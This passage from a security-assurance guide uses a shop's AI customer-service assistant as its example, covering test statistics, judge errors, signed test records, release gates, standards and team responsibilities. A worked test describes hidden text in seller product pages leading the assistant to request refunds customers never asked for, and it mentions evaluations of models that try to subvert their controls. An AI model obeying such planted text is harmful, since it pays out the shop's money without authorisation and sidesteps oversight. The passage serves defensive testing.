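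A run without successes therefore doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The team can calculate an upper bound by finding the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. For 300 attempts, solving (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the same answer.

| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
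|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The zero success rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are based on ten attempts at each goal. Even if those attempts had been independent, the results would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. The longer runs by Deep and colleagues showed that this is a problem in practice.

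An average can also hide the most dangerous attack. Suppose the shop tries 100 different attacks and one succeeds. Each attack might have a 1% chance of working, or 99 might never work while one works every time. The attack success rate is 1% either way, but in the second case an attacker who knows which attack works needs to send only one email. The team should repeat each attack and report the highest success rate of any single attack as well as the average.

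The acceptable success rate for an attack depends on the damage it would do. The shop might tolerate a 1% chance of success if the attack gets a 40-euro refund, but not if it gets the customer database. OWASP advises against dismissing high-impact outcomes merely because testers seldom saw them.

### When attempts are not independent

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran all ten attempts at each goal in one conversation, so the model could read its earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.6 refused with long explanations at first, then more briefly, and near the end with almost single words. Its tenth refusal was probably easier to predict than its first. Similarly, a model that has complied once may be more likely to comply again. Ten successes in one conversation are therefore weaker evidence of a 100% success rate than ten in separate conversations.

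Similar attacks cause the same problem. Suppose the shop sends 30 attacks ten times each, in fresh conversations, and all 300 attempts fail. If repeating an attack always gave the same result, the shop would have only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound would be 9.5%, not 1%. The correct bound is somewhere between the two, but the shop cannot work out where from a run with no successes. It would therefore learn more from trying another 30 kinds of attack than from repeating each old one ten more times.

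The 1% bound applies only to attacks like those in the suite, and repeating the suite more times doesn't extend it to new ones. Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers can also adapt to a defence, so a red team should be free to change its approach after every reply.

### Errors by an automated judge

Someone or something has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Code can do this if success leaves a definite trace, such as a payment or a made-up address in a reply. If success means "the assistant made a misleading promise", testers often use an LLM as the judge, and its mistakes distort the attack success rate:

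reported rate = true rate × share of successes recognised + (1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly marked as successes

Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts succeed. The judge recognises 90 of them but also marks 2% of the 9,900 failures as successes, which adds 198. The team reports a success rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%, and more than two-thirds of its reported successes are false. The team could correct for this if it knew the judge's error rates, but a small mistake in those rates matters when successes are rare. If the team thought the judge wrongly marked 1% of failures instead of 2%, its corrected estimate would be 2.1%, about twice the true rate.

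A judge that misses successes is more dangerous because the result looks reassuring. If it recognises only half of them, the upper bound on the attack success rate after 300 attempts with no reported success is 2% instead of 1%. A person should therefore read every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures.

Where possible, the team should avoid using an LLM to decide whether a finding is real. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes XBOW, an automated tester that reported 285 vulnerabilities and topped HackerOne's US ranking. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the project, attributes its success to confirming findings with fixed checks rather than language models.

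Fixed checks can also measure the wrong thing. For most goals, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian counted an attempt as successful only if the assistant made the forbidden request and repeated the result in its reply. If the assistant had deleted a record without mentioning it, the attempt would have counted as failed. For changes made without confirmation, they used the server's log instead, which was better because the log records what happened regardless of what the model writes.

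### One complete test

After the false recall, suppose the shop's AI team starts labelling memory notes that come from sellers' pages as untrusted. The model sees the label, and the team wants to know whether this is enough. The test might look like this:

| Part | Details |
|---|---|
| Claim | Text in an outside seller's product page cannot make the assistant pay a refund that the customer did not ask for. |
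| Setup | A copy of the live application with the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and screens. The payment service records refunds but pays nothing, and no employee approves any. Each attempt uses a new made-up customer who has bought a 40-euro kettle. |
| Attempts | The red team writes 60 different hidden texts and adds them through the sellers' form. Testers try each with five customers, 300 attempts in all. Each customer asks about a descaler and, in a later session, about a parcel. |
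| Ordinary requests | Another 100 made-up customers report a broken kettle. |
| Pass condition | The payment service records no refund in any of the attack attempts. At least 95 of the 100 genuine claims lead to an automatic refund, and the assistant refuses none. |
| First result | Fail. The service records four unrequested refunds, all caused by the same hidden text. It pays 98 genuine claims automatically and passes two to an employee. |
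| Not tested | Attachments, delivery notes and direct requests from customers. |

Before counting an attempt as failed, the testers confirm in the logs that the model received the hidden text. Otherwise, a search that never found the page would look like a successful defence. The payment service's log shows whether a refund happened, so no judge is needed.

The average attack success rate is 1.3%, but the one attack text that worked succeeded in four of five attempts. The label failed because it was only more text in the prompt. The team therefore changes the refund code to hold any refund for an employee to review if the prompt contains a note from a seller's page.

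The team then repeats the test with the original 60 texts and 20 new variations of the successful one, making 400 attempts. The service records no unrequested refunds. It pays 97 of the 100 genuine claims automatically and passes the other three to an employee. This version therefore meets the pass condition.

The logs also show that the model requested six unwanted refunds, or 1.5% of the attempts, and that the code held all six. The team should record both the number of requests and the number of payments. If it recorded only that no refunds were paid, a developer might later conclude that the model had learned to ignore such text, and might then remove the hold.

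## Evidence that the tests were done

The AI team ran the product-page test itself, so it knows the test passed. The CISO may see only a line in a project update, such as "security testing complete". To rely on that line, the CISO needs assurance, meaning justified confidence that a security claim is true, based on evidence that someone else can check.

### Three claims that people run together

"The assistant passed its security test" can mean that a test took place, that the test was good, or that the assistant is secure. Each claim needs different evidence.

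Ordinary records can show whether a test took place. At the shop, the logs of the test copy would contain 400 dated attempts by made-up customers, and the document store would contain the hidden texts that the red team planted.

How good the test was depends on which claim it tried to disprove, which routes it covered and whether it could have failed. The shop has strong evidence that it could have failed, because an earlier version of the assistant failed the same test by making four unrequested refunds. A team whose test has never failed can plant a flaw, for example by switching off the refund cap in the test copy. If the test still passes, it does not check the cap. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes, and a reader can look for both in the report without having seen the test.

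No single test can establish that the assistant is secure. The closest a company can get is to list the ways the application could do harm, with a limit or a test for each, and note what remains unresolved. The product-page test was good, but it didn't cover attachments or delivery notes. An assistant whose code strictly limits refunds might be safe even if nobody had tested it, but the CISO would have no grounds for believing so.

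### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Evidence about a test is stronger the harder it is to fake and the harder it is for an honest reader to misunderstand.

| Evidence | What faking it would take | How a reader can still be misled |
|---|---|---|
| A team's statement | Writing a sentence | "Tested" may mean a demonstration or a compliance review |
| A dated report | Writing a document, or putting a new date on an old one | It may describe an earlier version |
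| Raw results that someone can rerun | Inventing data that a second run would confirm | The second run may use another model or other settings |
| A machine-made, signed record tied to the exact version | Stealing the signing key or tampering with the test program | The test may be a weak one |
| A test by an independent party | Deceiving or winning over the tester | The tester may have had little time or access |

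*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) ranks evidence of a model's origin in a similar order, giving no points for an untracked origin, one for a stated one, two for a documented one and three for a cryptographically signed one. Its scale for red teaming is less convincing because it gives automated testing more points than structured testing. Automation only makes a test easier to repeat, and an automated suite can repeat the same weak attacks for years.

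The order in the table is a rule of thumb. A signature confirms which version the team tested and that nobody changed the result, while using an independent tester addresses the concern that the tester wanted the application to pass. An outside firm's report on last year's assistant may be weaker evidence than yesterday's signed record from the shop's own test system. The best evidence is a record for the current version, signed by an outside tester.

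Fewer results are repeatable than teams suppose. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, took 40 cases from public machine-learning projects and tried to run one processing step in each, twice on one version and once on the next. Only three cases gave a usable comparison. In 32, the step did not run properly, often because a file or software package was missing, and in four the same version gave two different outputs. Runs had no network access and a three-minute limit, so some of these steps would have worked under easier conditions. Before a company counts its raw results as repeatable, someone outside the AI team should repeat them once on a clean machine.

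### Signed test records

A digest is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it changes if even one letter of the file changes. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key produced a record and that nobody has altered it since. A signed test record that contains the digests of the system instructions, tools and code therefore ties a result to those exact contents.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla set six conditions that a record must meet before it counts towards a release:

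1. The signature comes from a system or person that the company has authorised for this particular test.
2. The rules for the test are still the current ones, including the list of inputs that the test depends on.
3. The record is for the same use and setting. A test of an internal demonstration does not count for the assistant that answers customers.
4. The digest of every listed input matches the version that is up for release.
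5. The record has not passed its maximum age.
6. The result is a pass.

Relying on a signed test result assumes that the test program reports what it measured and that nobody has stolen its signing key. If the AI team can edit the program, it can make the program sign a passing result every time. The security team should therefore hold the key and approve changes to the program.

### How a release gate works

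A release gate is a point in development that a version may pass only if set conditions are met. Suppose the shop's developers want to publish release 42, which rewords the refund rules in the system instructions. An automated gate could work like this:

1. The build system assembles the release and computes the digest of each part.
2. A planning program finds the tests that depend on the changed part, here the system instructions.
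3. The test system runs those tests on a copy of the assistant and signs a record of each. For the other tests, it reuses earlier records.
4. The gate takes the list of mandatory tests from the security team's policy and looks for a valid record of each.
5. The gate releases the version or holds it, and stores the decision with the reasons.

In the design by Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, the gate does not rely on the planning program to determine which tests were necessary. A mistake in the plan can therefore cause a delay or a wasted test, but it cannot allow the release of a version that lacks a mandatory record.

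The records should come from separate sources. In an example from *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an AI agent needs signed confirmations from the build system, the code review and the security scan before it can deploy new software. Each confirmation is valid for only one request, so the agent cannot reuse it. A gate refuses the request if any confirmation is missing or has expired. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a gate for models and other components that a company brings in, such as a downloaded adapter. The gate can allow, block or quarantine a component, and it records every decision in machine-readable form. Records of refusals are also useful because they show that the gate can block a component.

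Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared their gate with two weaker ones on nine kinds of fault and manipulation. The first weaker gate releases a version whenever all the planned tests have passed, as many build systems do. The second also requires a signed pass for every mandatory test, but does not check who signed it or which version it covers.

| What goes wrong | All planned tests passed | Signatures checked | Full gate |
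|---|---|---|---|
| The plan leaves out a test that the change made necessary | Released | Released | Held |
| The team presents a record from another deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Someone changes a fail to a pass after signing | Released | Held | Held |
| The model's developers sign their own result | Released | Released | Held |
| The record has expired | Held | Released | Held |
| The policy changed after the tests | Released | Held | Held |
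| The team submits a high-risk system as a low-risk one | Released | Released | Held |
| A mandatory test never ran | Released | Held | Held |
| An input that nobody listed has changed | Released | Released | Released |

The researchers wrote both the gate and the scenarios, with one example of each scenario, so eight out of nine is not a detection rate. The table is more useful as a list of questions for a company to ask about its existing gate. Most of the time goes into running the tests, so speed is no reason to skip the gate's checks. The full gate checked nine records in less than half a millisecond in almost every trial.

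### The OWASP verification standard

A gate needs a list of what to test, and OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* provides one. It has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, from training data to monitoring. Each requirement begins with "Verify that" and describes something a tester can check, whereas OWASP's Top 10 lists name weaknesses.

Every requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for all AI applications, including internal tools. Level 2 is for applications that face customers, handle personal data or make decisions with real consequences. OWASP recommends aiming for at least Level 2 for most live systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other targets that skilled attackers would choose. The shop's assistant writes to customers, reads their orders and pays out money, so it belongs at Level 2.

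The chapter on agents covers much of what the shop has already built. Its subjects include human approval for high-impact actions, separate identities for agents, limits on tools, and kill switches, according to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a commentary from LRQA, which sells assurance services.

Requirements have numbers such as v1.0-C9.4.3, meaning the third requirement in the fourth section of chapter 9 in version 1.0. OWASP recommends including the version because the numbers can change, and they already have. *Orchestration and Agentic Action*, a draft of chapter 9, refers to chapters 13 and 14, which version 1.0 does not have. A team that built its tests from a draft should recheck every number.

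### The shop's evidence file

An evidence file collects the proof for one application. This one uses five requirements. The first has the wording of version 1.0, and the kill switch requirement comes from Beard's list. The other three paraphrase drafts of chapters 9 and 11, so the shop would have to check them against the final text.

| Requirement | Test | Result | Version | Tester | Open weakness |
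|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent credentials rotate on a defined schedule (v1.0-C9.4.3) | Use an expired token; check the age of the key that requests tokens | Not met. The refund service refused the token, but the key is seven months old and has no schedule | Identity settings 6 | Security team | Exception until 31 January |
| Irreversible actions wait for approval | Send 20 refund requests above the cap straight to the refund service | Met. The service held all 20 | Refund code 9 | Test system | One employee can approve alone |
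| The team evaluates the model against known attacks | Plant 80 hidden texts in product pages, 400 attempts | Met. No unrequested refund paid; six requested and held | Release 42 | Red team | Attachments and delivery notes not tested |
| The attack suite runs at every model update | Match the last ten updates with the suite's records | Met. Ten out of ten | Suite 14 | Security team | None known |
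| A person can stop the agent | Disable the refund tool with 50 refunds waiting | Met. None went out | Refund code 9 | Analyst on duty | Not tried at night |

The first row shows how a team can pass a requirement by interpreting it loosely. The shop's tokens expire after fifteen minutes, which looks far better than any schedule, but the application requests them with a longer-lived key. A thief who had that key could keep requesting new tokens.

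The 20 held refunds in the second row are evidence only for the mechanism that blocks actions that need approval. According to the draft of chapter 9, the rule on which actions need approval and the log of approvals each require separate evidence.

The failed requirement and the untested inputs make the file more useful and more believable, because a file with no open weaknesses usually means that the testing wasn't thorough or that someone removed findings afterwards.

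### Exceptions that expire

The shop may reasonably publish release 42 with one requirement unmet, because replacing the key will take a few weeks and the release fixes another fault. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone entitled to make it, to go ahead with a known weakness. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate does not allow for risk acceptances, because a release must pass every mandatory test. A company that adopts such a gate has to add exceptions itself, or its developers will bypass it unofficially.

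The record of an exception should state the requirement, the weakness in plain words, the largest loss it could cause, any temporary protection, who accepted the risk, and when the exception ends. At the shop, the temporary protection might be an alarm if anyone uses the key from an unfamiliar server. The person who accepts the risk should sign the record. The gate should report "released with one exception", because "passed" would hide the weakness from the next reader.

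It is better to tie the exception to the weakness and an expiry date, and to end it early if the facts behind the decision change, for example if the shop raises the refund cap. If the exception covered only release 42, somebody would have to renew it every week and would soon stop reading it.

A gate checks only new releases, so if the exception expires on 31 January and the shop publishes nothing that week, the old key keeps working. The end date must therefore also trigger an alarm, and someone must then replace the key, switch off the affected tool or sign a new exception. It also helps to count renewals, because an exception on its fourth renewal has become the company's normal practice, and the CISO should judge it as such.

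In an emergency, such as the assistant sending out addresses, the analyst should be able to publish a correction without waiting for 400 test attempts. This exception could last 24 hours, during which the test system runs the missing tests.

### When a change makes evidence stale

Suppose the shop now switches to a cheaper model. Whether a record stays valid depends on what the test depended on:

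| Test | After a new model | After new system instructions | After new refund code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired token and age of the key | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Requests sent straight to the refund service | Valid | Valid | Stale |
| Hidden texts in product pages | Stale | Stale | Stale |
| Attack suite run at every model update | Stale | Valid | Valid |
| Refund tool disabled | Valid | Valid | Stale |

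Only two of the five records lapse when the shop changes the model, because the other three concern ordinary code and credentials. This is a further advantage of limits outside the model, since the evidence for them stays valid through a change that the shop may make several times a year. The product-page test still matters because, although the refund code would hold an unwanted refund whichever model requested it, the new model might request sixty instead of six, and employees would have to review them all.

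The table can be wrong if the shop's list of what each test depends on is incomplete, as such lists often are. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 saved changes in 714 public projects that use a tool for managing data-processing steps. The tool reruns a step only if one of its listed inputs has changed, which avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of the changes, it reused at least one result even though the code or settings behind that result had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects. Steps that evaluate a model, and so produce evidence, were the most exposed to this error.

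Many of these errors were harmless. The researchers examined 40 of them by hand and found that 36 involved a real unlisted input and 14 would plausibly have altered the result. One of the 14 involved a rewritten system prompt for LLM agents under test. Most of the projects were small and none was the shop's kind of application, so the percentages may not carry over to a company, but a company could easily make the same mistake.

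In January 2024, staff at the office that values homes for tax in Cook County, Illinois, corrected one line in the program that measures whether the valuations are fair. The office had left that program off the list of inputs in a system it uses regularly, so the tool would have presented the old measurements as current. The researchers found outdated results after 83 of 264 changes. In August 2024, the staff added the programs to the list, and none of the next 141 changes had the problem.

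Software can build much of the list automatically. When the researchers had it add all the code that each step uses, outdated results fell from 3.3% of changes to 0.4%, and the tool still avoided 81.6% of the work. Rerunning a random sample of reused tests is a weaker safeguard. If the shop reran 10% of them at each release, an unlisted input would have to matter in 29 releases (more than half a year if releases are weekly) before the chance of missing it fell below 5%.

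The model is the hardest input to identify exactly. A company that uses a model over the internet doesn't have the file, so it cannot compute the file's digest and must record the provider's name for the model instead. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine model providers publish. All nine offered dated or numbered names, but only five documented a name that customers can use to stay on one version, and only two published a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine let an outsider match a model's answer to the published evaluation of the model that produced it.

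The study covered only public documents, so providers may tell large customers more in private. One researcher scored the documents and the co-author audited the scores. The study also did not measure how often providers change a model without announcing it. Still, a signed record that names "deepseek-chat" could be genuine but describe a model the provider no longer serves. The shop should pin the model version where it can, send the model a fixed set of prompts every night to check whether its answers change, and set a short maximum age, such as 30 days, for any record that depends on the model.

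### What certificates and audit reports prove

Most certificates concern how a company is run. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI through policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and regular reviews. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, describes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as showing that such a management system exists. The certificate is good evidence that somebody at the shop has the job of assessing the assistant's risks, but it contains no results from an attack on the assistant.

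A SOC 2 report comes from an independent accounting firm that has examined a company's controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, so it provides evidence of what happened in practice. However, the company writes the description of the system that the accountants examine, so a reader should check whether that description includes the AI application and whether any of the controls concern prompt injection or tool calls.

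STAR for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's programme. It uses a catalogue of 247 control objectives, for which Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* reports 320 questions. At Level 1, a company answers the questions about itself and publishes the answers, without an outside audit. The listing is still a team's statement, but it is detailed and public, and the company would be embarrassed if it proved false. The company can add a badge called Valid-AI-ted, for which software checks the written answers, but this check cannot show whether the refund code works. At Level 2, an independent assessor examines the controls, usually as an extension of an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report.

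Even at Level 2, much of the assessment concerns procedures. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to determine whether technical audits such as red teaming are formalised. A provider could satisfy this with a well-organised red team even if the team's last report lists twenty unfixed flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* asks for an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. A provider that releases a new version every week and treats none of the changes as significant could satisfy this by having one version in 52 assessed.

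OWASP's Level 2 refers to how demanding the requirements are, while Level 2 in STAR for AI refers to who did the checking. If a seller advertises "Level 2" without naming the scheme, the buyer can't tell which is meant.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance but does not certify companies against it. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), also known as SP 800-218A, adds AI-specific practices to NIST's general framework for secure software development. It is for companies that make AI models, build systems on them or buy those systems. A team's statement that it follows SP 800-218A is a claim about how it works, and becomes evidence when the team shows what it did under each practice for the release in question.

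NIST's other document is unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The comment period ended in January 2026. Participants at a workshop that month asked for consistent terminology and raised the profile's stability over time as an issue, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026). Working sessions followed in April and May. NIST still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and now calls the project the *Cyber SI Profile*. SI stands for "super intelligence", which the US government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence", as *What AI's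 rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports. A supplier that claims to comply with the profile under either name can only mean a draft.

### What independence needs

An outside tester can still produce weak evidence if the company decides what the tester may see and say. In 2026, two of the largest AI developers published terms for letting outsiders work inside their companies. Most of this work concerns whether models deceive people or resist oversight, not whether a shop's AI assistant pays false claims, but a CISO who hires a red team also has to settle what the testers may see and say.

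Outside evaluators first need access. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations, each working within an agreed scope. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Staff from another, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), so outsiders will judge whether the company's tests are good.

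Critics find the access too narrow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share the complaint. The complaint is fair because a tester who sees only selected parts can honestly report no problems in them even if there are problems elsewhere. A narrow scope does less harm if readers know about it. Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and calls this agreement an essential part of the pilot.

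The tester must also be free to publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Some of these restrictions are legitimate, since a report that describes an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But a company could also use confidentiality to remove the finding itself.

METR's reviews partly make up for evidence missing from public reports. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received the complete text and assessed the redactions by criteria that included their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. METR also tries to mark each conclusion that rests on evidence the public cannot see, so that readers can tell where they have to trust METR. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that evidence included five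 passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The shop can write similar terms into a contract with a testing firm. The firm gets a copy of the assistant with its real permissions, the code and the logs. It may state in its report what the shop did not let it test. The shop may remove customers' details and hold back the description of an unrepaired flaw for 90 days, but it must mark every removal in the report and may not edit the conclusions. The CISO, not the AI team, should choose the firm and receive the report. Because the shop pays the firm, a firm that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's terms include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and a smaller company can at least change firms every few years.

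### Whether teams will work to the checklist

Many engineers dislike standards like OWASP's because a team that has to meet a list of requirements will try to satisfy the list rather than make the system secure. For example, under requirement v1.0-C9.4.3, credentials must rotate on a defined schedule, which a team could meet by rotating them once every ten years. A team can also tune the assistant until it passes the attacks in the test suite without learning whether it resists others. Nasr and colleagues tested defences that had performed almost perfectly against fixed lists of attacks, and these mostly failed against adaptive attackers.

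The standard's levels may make this worse. A draft of chapter 11, *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, requires running a fixed test suite at every model update at Level 1, but doesn't require testing with attacks designed to defeat the defences in use until Level 3. If the final version keeps that division, the shop could complete Level 2 without testing against such attacks.

Beard responds to the objection by recommending that companies use the standard as a library for design, test cases and purchasing, not as an annual checklist. That is good advice, but it relies on the goodwill of the people the objection is about. A better reply is that the list and the search for new flaws serve different purposes, and a company can organise them separately. Without a list, a busy team tests whatever comes to mind, and nobody notices that it forgot the kill switch. A list makes such omissions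 visible, which is a modest benefit, but a red team's talent can't replace it.

The company then has to make the list hard to game. The security team can replace a third of the attacks in the suite every quarter without showing the AI team the new ones in advance. It can also add numbers to requirements that have none, such as 90 days for credentials. The red team should spend part of its time testing without a list. If it finds ten flaws in a year and seven match no requirement in the evidence file, the company has been testing the wrong things and should add those seven to next year's file.

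## How security and AI teams divide the work

The shop's evidence file lists a key that nobody has replaced for seven months. The AI team may have assumed that the key was the security team's responsibility, since that team runs the identity service, while the security team may have assumed that whoever built the assistant looked after its keys. Both teams were competent, but the shop had not assigned the job to either.

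### Responsible, accountable, consulted and informed

Companies often divide work with a RACI chart, named after its four roles. The people responsible for a task do the work, and the person accountable for it answers for the result. People who are consulted give advice before a decision, and people who are informed hear about it afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (2024) applies these roles to data protection, model security and vulnerability handling.

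For example, an engineer on the AI team creates and installs a new key to replace the old one, so the engineer is responsible. The CISO is accountable and has to explain any delay. The engineer consults whoever runs the order database, because another program may use the same key, and informs the analyst on duty, who might otherwise mistake the change for a break-in.

Several people can be responsible for a task, but only one should be accountable. Responsibility charts often mistakenly name two accountable people or none. If the head of the AI team and the CISO must both approve changes to an AI assistant's memory, the head of the AI team may approve a change because security will look at it, and the CISO may approve it because the AI team has tested it. If nobody is accountable, the work gets done only if someone happens to think of it.

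A committee is useful for consultation, but making it accountable for a release can hide the same problem, because no single member has to answer for the release. *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026), from IANS, a research and advisory firm for CISOs, reports that half of organisations have a dedicated AI governance committee. The terms can also be misleading. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* describes a framework with "exactly one responsible party" for each component, but a RACI chart would call that party "accountable".

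CISOs have reached a similar conclusion about agents. Damore (2026) reports in *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* that more than 30 of them met weekly earlier in the year to develop shared guidance. The resulting *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (CyberRisk Alliance, 2026) advises that "Every agent needs an owner, permissions, logs, and accountability" and lists "Who owns those risks?" among eight questions a CISO should be able to answer for executives. It does not specify which team the owner should come from. The company has to decide that for each task rather than for each agent, because the best person to be responsible for a repair may be the wrong person to approve it.

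### Surveys of who owns AI security

Published surveys seem to conflict on who owns AI security. Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) ranks the CISO fourth, with 14.5% of answers, behind the chief information officer (CIO), who runs a company's IT (29%), the chief data officer (17.4%) and infrastructure teams (15%). But the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports that security teams lead AI protection in 53% of organisations. In ISACA's poll, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the CIO or chief technology officer, and 13% the CISO, while 20% did not know.

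A fourth survey covers only agents' access to systems. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, Baron (2026) found that security teams were mainly responsible for this access in 28% of organisations. Business Wire gives the survey's sample size and date.

| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | Subject of the question | Share naming the CISO or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | Over 275 US security and technology leaders, August–September 2025 | Proofpoint, a security vendor | Primary responsibility for AI security | 14.5% |
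| Cloud Security Alliance | 300 IT and security professionals, summer 2025 | Google, which sells cloud and security services | Who takes the lead in AI protection | 53% |
| ISACA | Over 3,400 professionals in audit, security and related fields, 2026 | ISACA, which sells training and certificates | Who is ultimately responsible if AI causes harm or serious error | 13% |
| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Aembit, which sells access management for agents | Who decides how agents sign in and reach systems | 28% |

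Much of the conflict between the three general surveys comes from differences in their questions, so all three could be right about the same company. "Taking the lead in protection" describes people who do the work, while "ultimately responsible" for harm describes someone who answers for the result. At the shop, an analyst who runs the screens and answers the alarms could correctly say that the security team leads AI protection. If the AI team reports to the CIO, a manager might give the CIO primary responsibility for its security. And if the assistant sent out customers' addresses, the managing director would have to explain it to them.

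Proofpoint's answer choices also matter, because they split the technology side of a company into three options (the CIO and IT, infrastructure, and the chief technology officer), which together received 56%. Another 10.1% chose shared responsibility. The CISO option included the whole security organisation, so the gap with the 53% is not explained by comparing one executive with a department. With about 275 respondents, only about 14 answers separate second place from fifth, so the ranking is fragile.

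Survey answers about who owns AI security may depend as much on the respondent's job as on the question. TechRound (2026) carries a press release about a survey of 1,000 IT professionals by the security vendor Heimdal. In the US, 29% of senior executives said their organisation had AI risk under control, against 7% of the mid-level staff managing it. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%. Heimdal measured confidence, not ownership. But if a person's job influences both kinds of answer, executives could answer ownership questions very differently from IT and security staff, even at the same companies.

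HiddenLayer (2026), another vendor, reports that 73% of 250 IT and security leaders have internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. The announcement does not define conflict, which could mean anything from a disagreement in a meeting to a control that nobody runs. Vendors also benefit when customers believe nobody is in charge. A CISO can learn more by separately asking several people in each team who may switch off a particular application, because different answers would reveal a gap in the company's own division of responsibility.

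### A chart for the shop's assistant

Besides the two teams, the shop's chart needs to include the head of customer service, who asked for the assistant, pays for it and benefits when it works. The consultancy Deloitte similarly recommends giving each significant use of AI a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, and mapping who may approve, pause or restrict it.

In this chart, A means accountable, R responsible, C consulted and I informed. An A belongs to the head of the team or department.

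| Task | AI team | Security team | Customer service | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A, R | C | C | No |
| Tests before release | A, R | C | I | Yes |
| Fixing what they find | A, R | C | I | No |
| Running the screens | C | A, R | I | No |
| Setting tool permissions | R | A | C | Yes |
| Answering alarms | C | A, R | I | No |
| Blocking a release | C | A, R | I | Yes |
| Accepting a remaining risk | R | C | A | Yes |

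The AI team writes the threat model because it knows where text enters the application, including less obvious places such as the application's memory. A security specialist contributes knowledge of attacks, and customer service staff know the tricks dishonest customers already use.

The AI team also fixes the flaws, because it can change the refund code without breaking something else. This row may need the most attention. At three summits in 2026, CISOs told the Cloud Security Alliance that AI tools now find so many flaws that sorting and fixing them has become the bottleneck. The Alliance's *AI Security Through the CISO Lens* (2026) describes an "absorption rate" proposed at the summits, which is the number of findings resolved divided by the number created. If the shop's tests produce ten findings a month and the AI team fixes six, the rate is 60%, and 48 findings remain open after a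 year. The CISOs were giving opinions, mostly about software flaws in general, but the measure would suit the shop too.

The security team runs the screens because it can update them for every application and compare alarms across applications. The exception is the output filter that looks up order numbers, which the AI team should maintain because it is part of the assistant's own code. The shop should give that filter a separate row so that two teams don't share this one.

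Alarms go to the security team because it will have an analyst on duty if refunds suddenly rise at 17:05. The analyst can disable the refund tool immediately but may need help to understand why the model triggered the refunds, so the AI team keeps an engineer on call.

### The disputed rows

The chart makes the head of the AI team accountable for running every required test before release and reporting the results honestly. The security team chooses the mandatory tests, supplies some of the attacks and holds the key that signs the records. People who want independent testing would make the CISO accountable instead, but the AI team may then treat testing as someone else's job and be the last to find out about failures. The chart covers the decision on whether the results are good enough separately, in the row on blocking a release.

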